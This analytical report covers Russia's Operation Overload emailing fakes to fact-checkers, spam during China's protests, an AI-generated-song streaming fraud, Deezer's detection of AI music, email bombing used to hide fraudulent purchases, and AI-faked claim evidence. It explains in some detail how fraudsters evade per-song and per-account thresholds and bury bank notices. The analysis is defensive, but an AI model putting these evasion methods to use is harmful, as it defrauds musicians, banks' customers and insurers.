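In *Operation Overload*, Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues (2024) collected more than 250 fabricated items that appeared between August 2023 and April 2024. Most were short videos that combined stock footage or old YouTube clips with subtitles and the logo of a well-known news outlet. The rest were photographs of graffiti, screenshots of invented newspaper articles, and imitations of Instagram posts. One video with the logo of the German news service BR24 claimed that a Ukrainian refugee working at the Berlin Aquarium had stolen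 tropical fish, eaten them and ended up in hospital. The photograph of the supposed thief came from a Russian dating site.

The graffiti photographs took more skill to fake. Hannes Mareen, an image forensics researcher at Ghent University, examined 53 of them and found signs of forgery in 42, though the signs were weak in ten of those. He thought a designer had probably drawn the graffiti and laid it over real photographs of walls, rather than generated the images with AI, because the AI tools of the time struggled with lettering and consistent perspective.

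The operators first post an item on Russian-language Telegram channels, and Kremlin-aligned websites then publish it. In one case, three channels posted the same image within a second of each other, about fifteen seconds after its first upload.

On X, formerly Twitter, one account posts a fake item and another replies to journalists and fact-checkers with a link to that post. In February 2024, an account posted a fake film poster about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. A few hours later, a second account began replying to other people's posts, and soon it had posted 128 replies aimed at more than 140 organisations. Some of the operation's accounts were new and had AI-generated portraits. At least 20 seem to have belonged to real people who had lost control of them.

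The operators also put one fake inside another, a tactic that Atanasova and colleagues call content amalgamation. For example, a doctored photograph of graffiti appears in a doctored screenshot of the newspaper *Le Parisien*, as if its journalists had reported on the graffiti. Anyone who looks up the story finds it in several places and may conclude that it is spreading by itself.

The operators email fact-checkers last, after posting the fake story online. The sender poses as a concerned citizen, writes from a Gmail account with a subject line such as "Please check", and lists links to the Telegram channels, X posts and websites where the story appears. The operators have thus prepared the evidence a fact-checker would look for when deciding whether the story deserves attention.

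### Emails collected and emails sent

CheckFirst and Reset Tech had no access to the senders' accounts for their first report, so they asked organisations for the messages they had received. Twenty organisations supplied 221 emails, many of them identical. On X, the researchers identified 100 accounts that spread the fakes and obtained complete records for 35 of them. CheckFirst's short summary of the findings, *Operation Overload*, reports nearly 2,400 posts on X aimed at more than 800 organisations.

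Those 800 organisations were targets on X, and most of them may never have received an email. Some were tagged only because a reply on X also tags any account that the original post mentions. Nearly 70% of the accounts belonged to journalists, news outlets and fact-checkers.

The researchers also looked for articles that resulted from the campaign. They found 250 for a sample of about 50 fake videos and graffiti images, an average of about five per fake. These included fact-checks and news reports about fact-checks. The researchers expected at least two or three times as many articles for the whole collection.

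Three months later, Atanasova, Lesplingart and Kuster (2024) published a much larger number in *Operation Overload Activity Update September 2024*. They estimated that the campaign had sent 71,000 emails since January. They had obtained a list of 245 addresses that the senders used, and they multiplied its length by the number of emails CheckFirst had received, assuming that every address got every email. Their conclusion describes the 71,000 emails as "received", although nobody counted close to that many.

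The 71,000 emails sent to 245 addresses average about 290 per address over eight months, or between one and two per working day. Whether this amounts to a flood depends on how many stories a fact-checker can handle. According to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), a monthly report from a European network of fact-checkers, 32 organisations published 1,361 fact-checks in June 2026, an average of about two each per working day. An organisation would have had little time for anything else if it had fully checked every Overload email and published an article on each, but it would have needed only a minute or two if it recognised the emails.

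Many fact-checkers have little capacity to spare. In IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), an international survey, 45.3% of organisations reported that their revenue fell in 2025, and 67.2% called their finances vulnerable.

CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, the announcement of a third report in 2025, describes a larger campaign that made more use of AI.

| | First report, 2024 | Third report, 2025 |
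|---|---|---|
| Period | August 2023 to spring 2024 | From September 2024 |
| Emails collected | 221 | Over 700 |
| Fabricated items | Over 250 | Nearly 600 |
| Main platforms | Telegram, X | Telegram, X, Bluesky, TikTok |
| Use of AI | Portraits for fake accounts | Many of the fakes, including imitated voices |

The operators probably produced more content, since the number of different fakes more than doubled. The rise in emails is weaker evidence, because CheckFirst was well known for studying the campaign by 2025 and more organisations may have forwarded to it the emails they received.

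The Lithuanian organisation Debunk.org was among the recipients. Its *Operation “Overload”* describes an analysis of 120 emails, and the organisation later examined 339, more than the 20 contributors to the first CheckFirst report supplied in total. Debunk.org extracted 106 images from the 339 emails and judged that about 83% had been manipulated to mislead. Its software classed 34% as wholly or partly AI-generated. That share is approximate, because Debunk.org also had a category for images that the software marked "uncertain" but gave at least a 55% chance of being AI-generated. Some images were scans of newspaper pages with no sign of editing, but a fact-checker would still have to examine them before setting them aside.

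The latest figures are for videos rather than emails. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Smirnova and Meyer, 2026) identifies 141 different videos about German state and local elections between 30 June and 28 August 2026, more than two a day, and attributes them to the campaign with high probability. The videos made false claims about 53 politicians, including accusations of murder, fraud and addiction. That summer the operators turned to the American midterm elections, using videos of celebrities with manipulated sound. *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) reports 16 of these.

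### To exhaust fact-checkers or to use them

The name Overload implies that the emails are meant to keep fact-checkers so busy with trivial fakes that they reach more important ones late or not at all. But the senders may instead want fact-checkers to publish debunks, because a debunk tells a large audience about a story that hardly anyone had seen. Atanasova and colleagues list both aims and compare the second to the marketing idea that there is no such thing as bad publicity.

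Recorded Future, a company that analyses security threats, judged in *Operation Overload Impersonates Media to Influence 2024 US Election* (2024) that the campaign "almost certainly" aims to overwhelm the resources of journalists, fact-checkers and researchers so that they cannot debunk Russian disinformation. It judged that the operators "very likely" also hope these people will inadvertently bring the fakes into mainstream debate. The company follows the American intelligence services' standard, in which "almost certainly" means a probability of 95–99% and "very likely" means 80–95%.

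That is high confidence for a claim about motives. Recorded Future studied the videos and social media accounts itself, but its case for the first aim relies heavily on CheckFirst's research, so it adds little independent confirmation. The second aim it describes also differs somewhat from the one CheckFirst describes. Recorded Future worried mainly that journalists would lend the fakes credibility by mistake, whereas Atanasova and colleagues thought the operators would be content with a correct debunk.

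The best evidence that the senders wanted to exhaust fact-checkers is that they emailed them directly, week after week. Someone who only wanted to deceive the public would have little reason to write to the people most likely to expose the deception. The timing of the emails is weaker evidence. They arrived from Monday to Friday, and Atanasova and colleagues report that they stopped for Western holidays such as the Ascension weekend of 9 and 10 May 2024, so the senders may have wanted to catch people at their desks. But 9 May is also a public holiday in Russia, and the same researchers mention a fake that reached newsrooms by email that day.

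The quality of the fakes is evidence against the exhaustion theory. A good decoy takes a long time to disprove, but a reverse image search is enough to debunk the fish thief story. Other items take longer, especially the graffiti, for which even specialist software often gave uncertain results. None of these researchers names an important false story that escaped scrutiny because fact-checkers were busy with the emails.

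Some direct evidence supports the publicity reading. In February 2024 a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one of the emails with an assessment of the stories. The sender thanked the journalist and asked whether as many people as possible could see the work. Atanasova and colleagues take this as proof of the operators' intentions, which seems too strong, because the sender was posing as a concerned citizen and a real one might well have asked the same thing.

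They also traced how one fake spread over time. Posts about it peaked when fact-checkers published their debunks and then stopped, apart from a few attempts to revive the story weeks later. The operators may have stopped because they wanted a debunk and had got one, or because the story no longer fooled anyone.

*Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) examines a related operation through hacked correspondence between Russia's Presidential Administration and the Social Design Agency, a company that spreads disinformation on its behalf. Agency staff kept a folder for the Administration on the effects of their work, in which they filed debunks of a false story that Zelensky had bought a yacht alongside reposts of it. Reporting to a client in this way gives staff a reason to want debunks even if no reader believes the story.

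The folder concerns Doppelgänger, a campaign that imitates Western media websites. Its connection with Overload is only presumed. According to Smirnova and Meyer, the two campaigns share methods and distribution networks, and a leaked presentation from an organisation that appears in the agency's documents lists one of Overload's Telegram channels. Recorded Future tracked the campaigns separately in 2024 but did not rule out a link.

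ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) suggests that the operators contact fact-checkers either to distract them or to generate coverage that makes the campaign look influential. The evidence for publicity is a little more direct, but the two aims are compatible, because a fact-checker loses time investigating an email and gives the campaign publicity if they then publish a debunk.

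How a fact-checker should respond to one of these emails depends on what the senders want. If they want to waste fact-checkers' time, a brief standard debunk is a good response because it is quick to write and warns others, but if they want publicity, even that helps them. CheckFirst advises journalists who write about a single fake to explain the campaign behind it. ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, recommends reporting on Overload only when real users engage with its content, when its tactics change, or when large datasets reveal patterns that would help people detect it.

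Ignoring the emails would defeat both aims, but a fact-checker who discards everything from the campaign will probably be slow to respond when one of its fakes spreads. Early in 2025, a fake video claimed that the American aid agency USAID had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine. Accounts with no connection to the network shared it, and it reached millions of people despite the debunks. Most of the campaign's other posts from that period failed to spread. The video was one of 135 items that ISD studied. Joseph Bodnar, a manager at ISD, said that one success in a hundred videos would be enough for the operators.

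### How the emails lost their effect

SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* gives the clearest account of the effect on fact-checkers, drawing on the experience of three from Southeast Europe. Jordi Ilić of the Croatian organisation Faktograf took the first few emails for genuine enquiries, until suspicious attachments and links to Telegram groups began to appear. Darvin Murić of Raskrinkavanje in Montenegro regretted the minutes colleagues wasted clicking through the emails when they could have been doing something more useful. The emails did not disrupt the newsroom's work as a whole, however, and even at its height the campaign seems to have taken up staff time there without overwhelming them.

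The emails soon became easy to recognise. Vesna Radojević of Raskrikavanje in Serbia described them as stereotypical work by bots. They always came in English, used words such as "scandal" and "shock", and contained mostly links and photographs. Fact-checkers warned one another through their European network and passed examples to CheckFirst and Reset Tech. SEE Check concluded that the campaign was still active but no longer overloading anyone in the region.

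This defence works for much the same reason as merging identical alerts. The senders had a list of 245 addresses, but once one organisation has recognised an email and shared its finding, the others can discard their copies without checking the story. This also addresses a weakness that Atanasova and colleagues noticed in 2024, when fact-checkers duplicated each other's work and sometimes published dozens of articles about the same fake.

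The defence depends on the emails resembling each other. So far the operators seem to have used AI mainly to make more and better fakes, and have kept sending them in a form that experienced recipients recognise immediately. A language model could easily write each recipient a different message, in the local language and about local politics. Fact-checkers could still share the stories and links, but they would have to read more of each email before recognising them.

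Familiarity also creates risks. Radojević pointed out that someone who has received harmless emails for months may eventually click on one that installs spyware. A fact-checker who has learned to delete messages that say "please check" could also delete a reader's genuine warning. Ilić was more concerned about newsrooms outside the fact-checking community, where journalists may not know about the campaign.

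The evidence from Southeast Europe is encouraging but limited to three people's recollections. Nobody recorded how many hours the emails took up or which investigations they delayed, and the evidence doesn't show how well a small local newspaper coped.

Overload has mostly done poorly with the general public too. In the second quarter of 2025, X removed 73% of the posts ISD sampled, up from 20% in the first quarter, while TikTok and Bluesky removed more than 90%. ISD found no notable engagement from real users with the remaining posts. Some of the TikTok accounts had more likes than views, which suggests bots supplied the likes.

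These results cannot show what the operators wanted. They may have tried to exhaust fact-checkers and failed, or they may have wanted only publicity and wasted fact-checkers' time in the process.

### Spam during the protests in China

There is little doubt that somebody is sending Operation Overload's fakes to fact-checkers on purpose. It can be harder to tell whether a flood of content is deliberate, as it was on Twitter in November 2022. As protests against Covid restrictions spread through China, people who searched Twitter for the Chinese names of cities such as Beijing and Shanghai found page after page of adverts for escorts and gambling, which made news and footage of the protests hard to find.

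The *Washington Post* reported this as a Chinese propaganda effort to obscure the protests. Alex Stamos, who then directed the Stanford Internet Observatory, also thought at first that the spam was a deliberate attempt to make them less visible. This explanation was plausible because the Chinese government had an obvious motive, the timing fitted, and the spam had the effect a censor would want.

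Later analysis cast doubt on it. Commercial spammers had been adding the names of Chinese cities to such adverts long before the protests, because people search for local services by city. Many of those who noticed the spam that weekend had probably never searched for these names before, so they had nothing to compare it with.

Search results can also show a surge that didn't happen. Twitter deletes spam, but not immediately, so a search finds more of this week's spam than of last month's. An analyst who plots the surviving posts by date will see a steep rise towards the present even if the spammers have posted at a constant rate. To tell whether spam had really increased, the analyst would need copies of the posts collected before Twitter deleted any, or a record of earlier searches made in the same way.

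Even a real increase would not have shown who was responsible. Spammers often attach their adverts to whatever people are searching for, and many people were searching for Chinese cities that weekend. These doubts do not rule out government involvement. The government could have paid existing spammers to post more, which would have looked much like ordinary commercial spam to outsiders.

Whoever sent the spam, it hid footage of the protests, but Twitter's staff needed to know whether the senders were ordinary spammers or a government that would adapt to the company's filters.

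Researchers have better evidence about Overload because they can compare what different recipients got. Many organisations received identical emails, and the senders had often edited their account profiles shortly beforehand. Atanasova and colleagues found that one sender's account was in use from a Russian internet address when its emails went out in August 2024. This evidence helps establish that the campaign is coordinated and where it comes from, but it is much less useful for determining whether the people running it would rather see a fact-checker give up or publish.

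## Streaming fraud spread across AI-generated songs

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, needed his fakes to go unnoticed, unlike the people behind Operation Overload, who wanted fact-checkers to look at theirs. Between 2017 and 2024 he used bots to play songs he owned on services such as Spotify and Apple Music, and collected the royalties. To keep any one song from standing out, he spread the plays over hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs.

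Most public details of the scheme come from the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). Smith pleaded guilty to only one of its three counts, so some details remain allegations, but many come from his own emails.

### Fake listeners for fake songs

Streaming services generally set aside a share of their revenue and divide it among musicians and songwriters in proportion to their plays, so a fake play takes a little money from everyone else. If 1% of plays are fake, a musician who should have received $1,000 gets $990 and probably won't notice.

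Smith bought email addresses in bulk and paid people in the United States and abroad to use them to open streaming accounts under invented names. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts. He usually chose family plans, which cost less per person, and paid with debit cards from a company that issues them for employees, telling the company that the invented people were his staff. The accounts ran side by side in browser tabs on rented cloud computers, where small programs kept the songs playing. He disguised the connections to hide from the services that they all came from his home.

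As early as March 2018, a distributor, a firm that delivers music to streaming services, warned Smith that one of his songs showed the usual signs of abuse. In October, after reports from several services, it told him it planned to withdraw all his releases. That month he wrote to two associates that "we need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". Checks on individual songs were evidently working, and Smith had worked out that he could get round them by spreading the streams across many songs.

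Smith owned only a small catalogue. He had already used a music publicist's songs and tried to sell fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough material. In 2018 the head of an AI music company began supplying him with songs, soon thousands a week. Smith gave them randomly generated titles and artist names, such as the song "Zygotic Washstands" and the performer "Calm Baseball".

### From accounts to income

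On 20 October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate of what the bots could earn.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bot accounts | 52 cloud accounts × 20 | 1,040 |
| Plays per day | 1,040 × 636 | 661,440 |
| Royalties per day | 661,440 × $0.005 | $3,307.20 |
| Royalties per month | $3,307.20 × 30 | $99,216 |
| Royalties per year | $3,307.20 × 365 | $1,207,128 |

An account that plays 636 songs a day starts a new one every 2 minutes and 16 seconds, day and night.

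Smith wrote this a year before he began to use AI-generated songs, and the calculation doesn't include the number of songs. His income depended on the total number of plays, so extra songs only reduced the risk that someone would notice.

The half-cent royalty was his own estimate and may have been too high. In February 2024 he boasted of more than 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, which works out to about 0.3 cents a play. But the monthly income in the email was realistic, since he told his suppliers in June 2019 that the fake plays were earning about $110,000 a month.

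### Why a threshold for each song fails

If the bots divide their 661,440 daily plays evenly, the plays per song fall in proportion as the catalogue grows.

| Songs in the catalogue | Daily plays per song | Daily royalty per song | Daily plays per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,614 | $33.07 | 636 |
| 1,000 | 661 | $3.31 | 636 |
| 10,000 | 66 | $0.33 | 636 |
| 100,000 | 7 | $0.03 | 636 |
| 300,000 | 2 | $0.01 | 636 |

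Suppose a service inspects every song with more than 1,000 plays in a day. Smith can avoid inspection by spreading his plays across 662 songs. If the service lowers the threshold to 100 plays, he needs 6,615 songs, and if it lowers it to 10, he needs 66,144. At that threshold, the service also has to inspect every legitimate song with more than 10 plays a day.

Under a contract from February 2019, the AI company provided Smith with between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month, and he paid the greater of $2,000 or 15% of his revenue from the AI songs. The price was the same however many songs the company delivered, so extra songs cost him almost nothing. AI mattered to the fraud because human musicians could hardly have offered such terms.

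Prosecutors overstated how thinly Smith could spread the plays. They wrote that if a billion plays were divided among tens of thousands of songs, each song would be streamed only "a couple of times". Each would actually get at least 10,000 plays. If Smith's 4 billion plays were divided among 300,000 songs, each would get more than 13,000, or about seven a day over five years, divided among several services. An obscure but genuine song might get as many plays, so even a service that added up each song's plays over the years would have had trouble identifying Smith's.

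### Looking at accounts and payments instead

As the last column of the table shows, each account made 636 plays a day however many songs Smith owned. A service that inspected every account with more than 300 daily plays would have caught all 1,040. It would also have flagged some honest customers, such as a shop that plays music all day.

Smith could also have spread the plays across more accounts, but each account needs a paid subscription. If a place on a family plan costs $3 a month and each play earns half a cent, an account must play 20 songs a day to cover its subscription. If Smith had limited each account to a more believable 60 songs a day, he would have needed 11,024 accounts to keep up the same number of plays, and his subscriptions would have risen from $3,120 a month to $33,072, a third of his income. At 20 songs a day, he would have needed 33,072 accounts and earned nothing.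 A threshold for each account therefore doesn't make the fraud impossible, but it reduces the profit, because the fraudster must buy more subscriptions to make each account's behaviour look more normal.

The subscription payments also linked the accounts. Smith's debit cards carried dozens of invented names, but they came from a single company that normally serves employers. A service could have searched for groups of accounts that paid with such cards and played the same unknown songs.

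The royalties also had to reach Smith. In April 2023 bots played his songs 80.9 million times on YouTube Music, nearly nine times the figure for Taylor Swift's entire catalogue, according to Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs*. Across a catalogue of 300,000 songs, that would be an unremarkable nine or so plays a day for each, but the monthly total is implausibly high for one little-known songwriter.

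In March and April 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, an American non-profit that collects some songwriting royalties from streaming services and passes them on, stopped paying Smith and confronted him. Prosecutors did not explain what made the collective suspicious. It was well placed to notice the fraud because it pays songwriters and can add up their plays across services. A fraudster could also divide the income among several payees, but would then need accomplices or more false identities.

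Suspicion alone did not stop the scheme. Smith denied everything in 2018, 2019 and again in 2023, when his representatives told the collective that he had written all the songs himself. According to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026), he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026, and Judge John Koeltl sentenced him on 6 October.

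Cooke (2026) reported in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that prosecutors had asked for close to four years. Smith's lawyers argued that he should avoid prison, partly because the scheme had not really affected any artists or songwriters. The prosecution and music industry groups disputed this. The shared pool helps explain the lawyers' argument, since no single musician need have lost much. Smith agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. The indictment had put his takings at more than $10 million.

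### Half of all uploads, a few per cent of plays

Smith needed a business partner to get AI-generated songs in bulk, but today anyone can make them. In October 2026, the French streaming service Deezer counted nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks arriving a day, more than half of all new music on peak days, according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. In January the number was 60,000, according to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*.

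AI-generated tracks account for only 1–3% of plays on Deezer. The company found that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. If both figures held for the same period, fraudulent plays of these tracks would make up at most about 2.6% of all plays on Deezer.

Wendel thinks it is evident that people upload these tracks mainly to commit fraud. That may be right, but the 85% is a share of plays. A few people with many bots could produce most of the plays even if most uploaders were only hoping for an audience. Deezer's own policy probably raises the figure too, because it keeps AI-generated tracks out of recommendations, which reduces the number of real people who hear them but doesn't affect bots.

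### How Deezer recognises AI-generated music

If each track lasted three minutes, Deezer would need more than 560 people working eight-hour days to listen to one day's AI-generated uploads. They would also be poor judges, since 97% of people in a 2025 survey commissioned by Deezer could not distinguish two AI-generated songs from a real one. Deezer therefore relies on software that looks for traces of the generator in the sound.

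Most music generators produce a compressed version of a song and then expand it into a full recording. The expansion leaves faint peaks of energy at predictable frequencies. The position of these peaks depends on the generator's design, not on the music it learned from, according to *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), a paper written partly at Deezer. A detector that Deezer's researchers published earlier averages the energy at each frequency over a whole track, subtracts the smooth background, and uses a simple statistical model to look for the remaining peaks. Deezer's working tool is proprietary and may differ from this detector.

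Each generator leaves its own pattern, which a detector has to learn from examples. Deezer's tool can recognise music from the most widely used generators, including Suno and Udio, and the company reports progress on detecting others without examples. But its researchers have acknowledged that people can bypass the tool, according to GBH's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025).

When the tool identifies a track as fully AI-generated, Deezer labels it for listeners and excludes it from automatic recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer also plans to introduce an option before the end of 2026 that lets users remove all such tracks from their search results.

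### What is known about the errors

Deezer promises a false-positive rate below 0.01% for its detection tool on the sales page *Detect AI music*, but does not describe the test behind that figure. Schmahl, a journalist at the website Gearnews, adds that the tool misses two AI-generated tracks in a thousand. If both figures are right, on a day with 90,000 AI-generated tracks and about as many others, the tool would correctly flag about 89,800 tracks as AI-generated and wrongly flag at most nine. Precision can be this high because about half the tracks are AI-generated, a far higher base rate than in intrusion detection.

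*MUSEBENCH* (2026), an independent comparison of detectors, gives Deezer's published detector a balanced accuracy of 97.6%, which is the average of its success rates on AI-generated and human music. If the detector were wrong about 2.4% of human tracks, it would mislabel more than 2,000 a day, far more than the earlier figure of nine. The tool Deezer uses may well be better than the published one.

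Accuracy also depends on how people alter a song before uploading it. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) reached 99.8% accuracy in their own test at Deezer but warned that a good score was "not the end of the story". Dugelay and colleagues tested the frequency-peak method on Suno version 5 songs that they had sped up or slowed down, which moves the peaks. Their published scores imply that a detector trained only on unaltered songs found fewer than 1% of the altered ones. Their new detector, which looks for the same pattern of peaks even if it has moved, found about 98%. When they changed the pitch instead, it found only about one in six, although a different threshold might have improved this.

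These weaknesses favour fraudsters, who have a reason to alter their songs. A song that an honest amateur uploads straight from Suno is easier to detect.

### A synthetic song can have real listeners

A label that marks a song as AI-generated doesn't identify who is playing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Many of them may not have known the track was AI-generated, but they are real listeners. By Deezer's figures, at least 15% of the plays of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were not fraudulent.

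Bots can also play human-made music. Smith started out with other people's songs, which a detector of AI-generated music would not have flagged.

Deezer excludes tracks labelled as AI-generated from its recommendations, but it removes plays from the royalty calculation only if it separately finds that someone manipulated them. It checks every track for manipulation, whether or not the track is AI-generated. In July 2026 Deezer also announced that it would delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for several months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). Deleting unplayed tracks may remove many abandoned uploads, but it would not affect a catalogue like Smith's, in which bots play every song a few times.

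Mistakes of either kind hurt honest musicians. A musician whose song is wrongly labelled as AI-generated loses recommendations and playlist places, and soon also the listeners who filter out AI-generated music. Dugelay and colleagues warn that false positives can irreparably harm musicians' finances and reputations, and recommend that a person review the evidence before a platform acts. They also note that many musicians now use AI for part of their work, so a yes-or-no label can penalise legitimate songs.

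Musicians wrongly found to have committed fraud lose their royalties, and the finding is hard to contest because they don't control who plays their songs. Someone who hires a promotion company may not know that it uses bots. An innocent musician would have written much the same letter that Smith sent to a streaming service in 2019. Smith falsely claimed that he had only worked with promoters who said they were legitimate, and complained that the service had withheld his money without giving him any proof or a chance to defend himself.

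## Bank and insurance fraud: flooded inboxes, fabricated evidence and over-reporting

Smith had to deceive streaming services and the organisations that paid him. A thief who shops with a stolen card or account usually has to keep the owner from noticing as well, because the bank or shop emails the owner about the purchase. The owner will recognise the fraud on reading that email, but the thief can buy enough junk email to bury it for a few dollars.

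### How a flood hides a purchase

Security specialists call this method subscription bombing or email bombing. The attacker already has the victim's card details or has broken into one of the victim's accounts. A script enters the victim's email address in sign-up forms on hundreds or thousands of websites, which reply with welcome messages, newsletters and confirmation requests. During the flood, the attacker buys something or moves money. Other messages soon bury the real notice of the transaction, and by the time the victim finds it, the goods may have shipped.

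The University of Aberdeen's *Email Bombs* describes a flood of emails that hid two notices, one about a changed delivery address and one about the purchase of a console. In February 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it was receiving more and more reports of such floods. The NCSC's *Week 6* (2026) bulletin calls them a targeted distraction that may look like ordinary spam.

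In *Subscription Bombing*, Payer and Wüest (2026) measured 24 email floods that hit staff at medium-sized and large European companies between October and December 2024. Wüest works for xorlab, the email security company that collected the data. The floods delivered 46,970 emails, an average of 1,957 each, at an average rate of 1,516 an hour. The recipients normally received fewer than ten an hour. Half of the floods came on a Friday, and none started between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. Most victims were managers whose addresses were public or easy to guess.

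Spam filters miss many of the emails because they come from real companies with good reputations, and each looks different. Microsoft's filter rated over 70% of them as harmless. Attackers don't need AI for any of this. Payer and Wüest got an AI agent to fill in sign-up forms by itself, but saw no sign that attackers were using one.

Flooding an inbox already costs so little that cheap AI could hardly lower the price much further. One service that Payer and Wüest examined charges $1 for 1,000 emails. In their larger trial of the service on their own mailboxes, 24% of the emails reached the inbox. At that rate, getting 1,957 emails into an inbox would cost about $8. Based on its order numbers, the service appeared to be running more than 22 campaigns an hour. Payer and Wüest estimate that a victim needs nearly two hours to delete 1,000 such emails and unsubscribe from the lists.

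It is less clear how many floods hide a fraud. People also use floods to harass someone or disrupt a company's work. Payer and Wüest could not see what the attackers did elsewhere during the 24 floods. The two managers they studied most closely, both at one company, reported no trouble with their accounts. Payer and Wüest suspected that the attackers had planned to phone the managers, pose as technical support and install ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The evidence for hidden purchases comes from individual cases. In 2024, for example, one person found a receipt for a new iPhone among the junk.

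Microsoft (2025) reports in its annual *Digital Defense Report* that attackers used to flood inboxes as a smokescreen, but now often do so to prepare for a call from fake technical support, which offers to stop the emails. These attackers want the victim to notice the flood. Even so, camouflage is better documented here than in the flooding of security analysts, where named cases are hard to find.

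### Getting the warning through

The Swiss agency advises victims to search the inbox for words such as "password", "payment", "order" or "security" rather than delete everything in a panic, and to check their bank and card accounts directly.

Searching the inbox for "password" helps only up to a point. The floods against the two managers included 77 password-reset emails to one and 49 to the other, mainly from lifestyle and food websites. The attackers had opened many of the accounts on these sites just to request the resets. Either manager would have had to sort through dozens of decoys in the search results. Checking the targeted account directly takes the same time however many emails arrive.

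A second notice through another channel has the same advantage, because a flood of emails cannot bury a message in the bank's app. However, an attacker who controls the account may be able to switch app notices off. Text messages offer less protection, since the service that Payer and Wüest examined also sells floods of texts. Neither Payer and Wüest nor the Swiss agency measured how many frauds a second notice prevents, so the argument for it is based on how the attack works.

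Banks can go further and hold an unusual payment until the customer approves it. If the attacker buries the request, the payment fails. But an honest customer who overlooks the request also has to wait.

Payer and Wüest recommend that email providers hold back messages from senders who have never written to the user before. The victim's bank has usually written before, so its warning stays visible. But if the thief buys from a shop that the victim has never used, the shop's confirmation is held back with the junk.

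The flood is also a warning of fraud. An email provider can easily detect a jump from ten messages an hour to 1,500, but it can't see the card payment, which the bank sees without seeing the inbox. A victim who knows what these floods are for can make the connection and ring the bank before finding the hidden email.

### How much evidence is fake

Insurers, employers and shops often pay out based on a photograph. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a briefing from an American law firm, shows how AI can make a slightly damaged car look badly damaged in a photo. AI can also produce a fake lunch receipt for an expense claim, or a picture of broken goods for a refund.

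Insurers publish figures for fraud as a whole. British insurers detected more than 98,400 fraudulent claims worth £1.16 billion in 2024, according to *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top £1 billion* by their trade association, the ABI. The number of claims rose 12% from the year before, but their value rose only 2%. Aviva (2026), a large British insurer, found more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025. It reports a growing number of claims with AI-generated images, especially in motor insurance, but does not say how many. Admiral, another British insurer, detected £86.8 million of fraudulent claims in 2025 and mentions AI-altered pictures of damaged watches.

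These totals include staged crashes, inflated repair bills and invented injuries, so they cannot show how much fraud depends on AI. They also count only what insurers detect, so a better fraud team raises the total even if customers are no more dishonest than before.

The most specific figures on synthetic evidence come from AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims. In March 2025 it found no AI-generated receipts among the fakes it flagged. By September the share was about 14%, according to ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025), and by mid-May 2026 it was 70.8%. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* reports that the last figure covers 1,471 receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, worth $148,143 in total.

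That works out to about $101 a receipt and two receipts per employee. In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's co-founder says fakes are still an extremely small percentage of all receipts. AI has largely replaced older ways of faking a receipt, but the figures do not show that fake receipts have become common. Part of the rise may also come from improvements in AppZen's software, which can count only the fakes it recognises.

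The co-founder also said that employees keep the sums below the limit for automatic approval. This is the kind of dilution Smith used, and a company can counter it in a similar way, by adding up each employee's small claims over several months.

Surveys are weaker evidence. In a survey by Verisk, which sells data and software to insurers, one in three consumers said they would consider digitally altering an image or document to strengthen a claim (*AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud*, 2026). Many of them may never make a dishonest claim.

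### What a detector's mistakes cost honest claimants

A genuine claim can include a fake document. PYMNTS reports a survey in which some employees said they had used AI to recreate lost receipts, which may have been for real expenses. Verisk points out that people now routinely use AI to brighten or sharpen photographs, so a detector can correctly flag an altered picture and still lead the insurer to suspect an honest customer. Such alerts are accurate but trivial, like those that fill security teams' queues.

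Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims with photographs in a year, averaging £2,000 each, and 1,000 of them rely on fabricated images. Its detector catches 90% of the fabrications. An investigator needs two hours to check each flagged claim, and the insurer has four investigators, each with 1,600 hours a year for this work. The table compares a detector that wrongly flags 2% of honest claims with one that wrongly flags 3%.

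| | 2% wrongly flagged | 3% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated claims flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Honest claims flagged | 1,980 | 2,970 |
| Honest customers' money held up | £3.96 million | £5.94 million |
| Hours of checking needed | 5,760 | 7,740 |
| Hours available | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Unchecked claims after a year | 0 | 670 |

The worse detector wrongly flags one more honest claim per hundred than the better one, which is enough to push the work past the investigators' capacity. The backlog then grows all year, and a customer whose claim joins the queue at the end of the year waits about 11 weeks. With the better detector, the investigators keep up and an honest customer waits a few days. More than three-quarters of the people in the worse detector's queue are honest.

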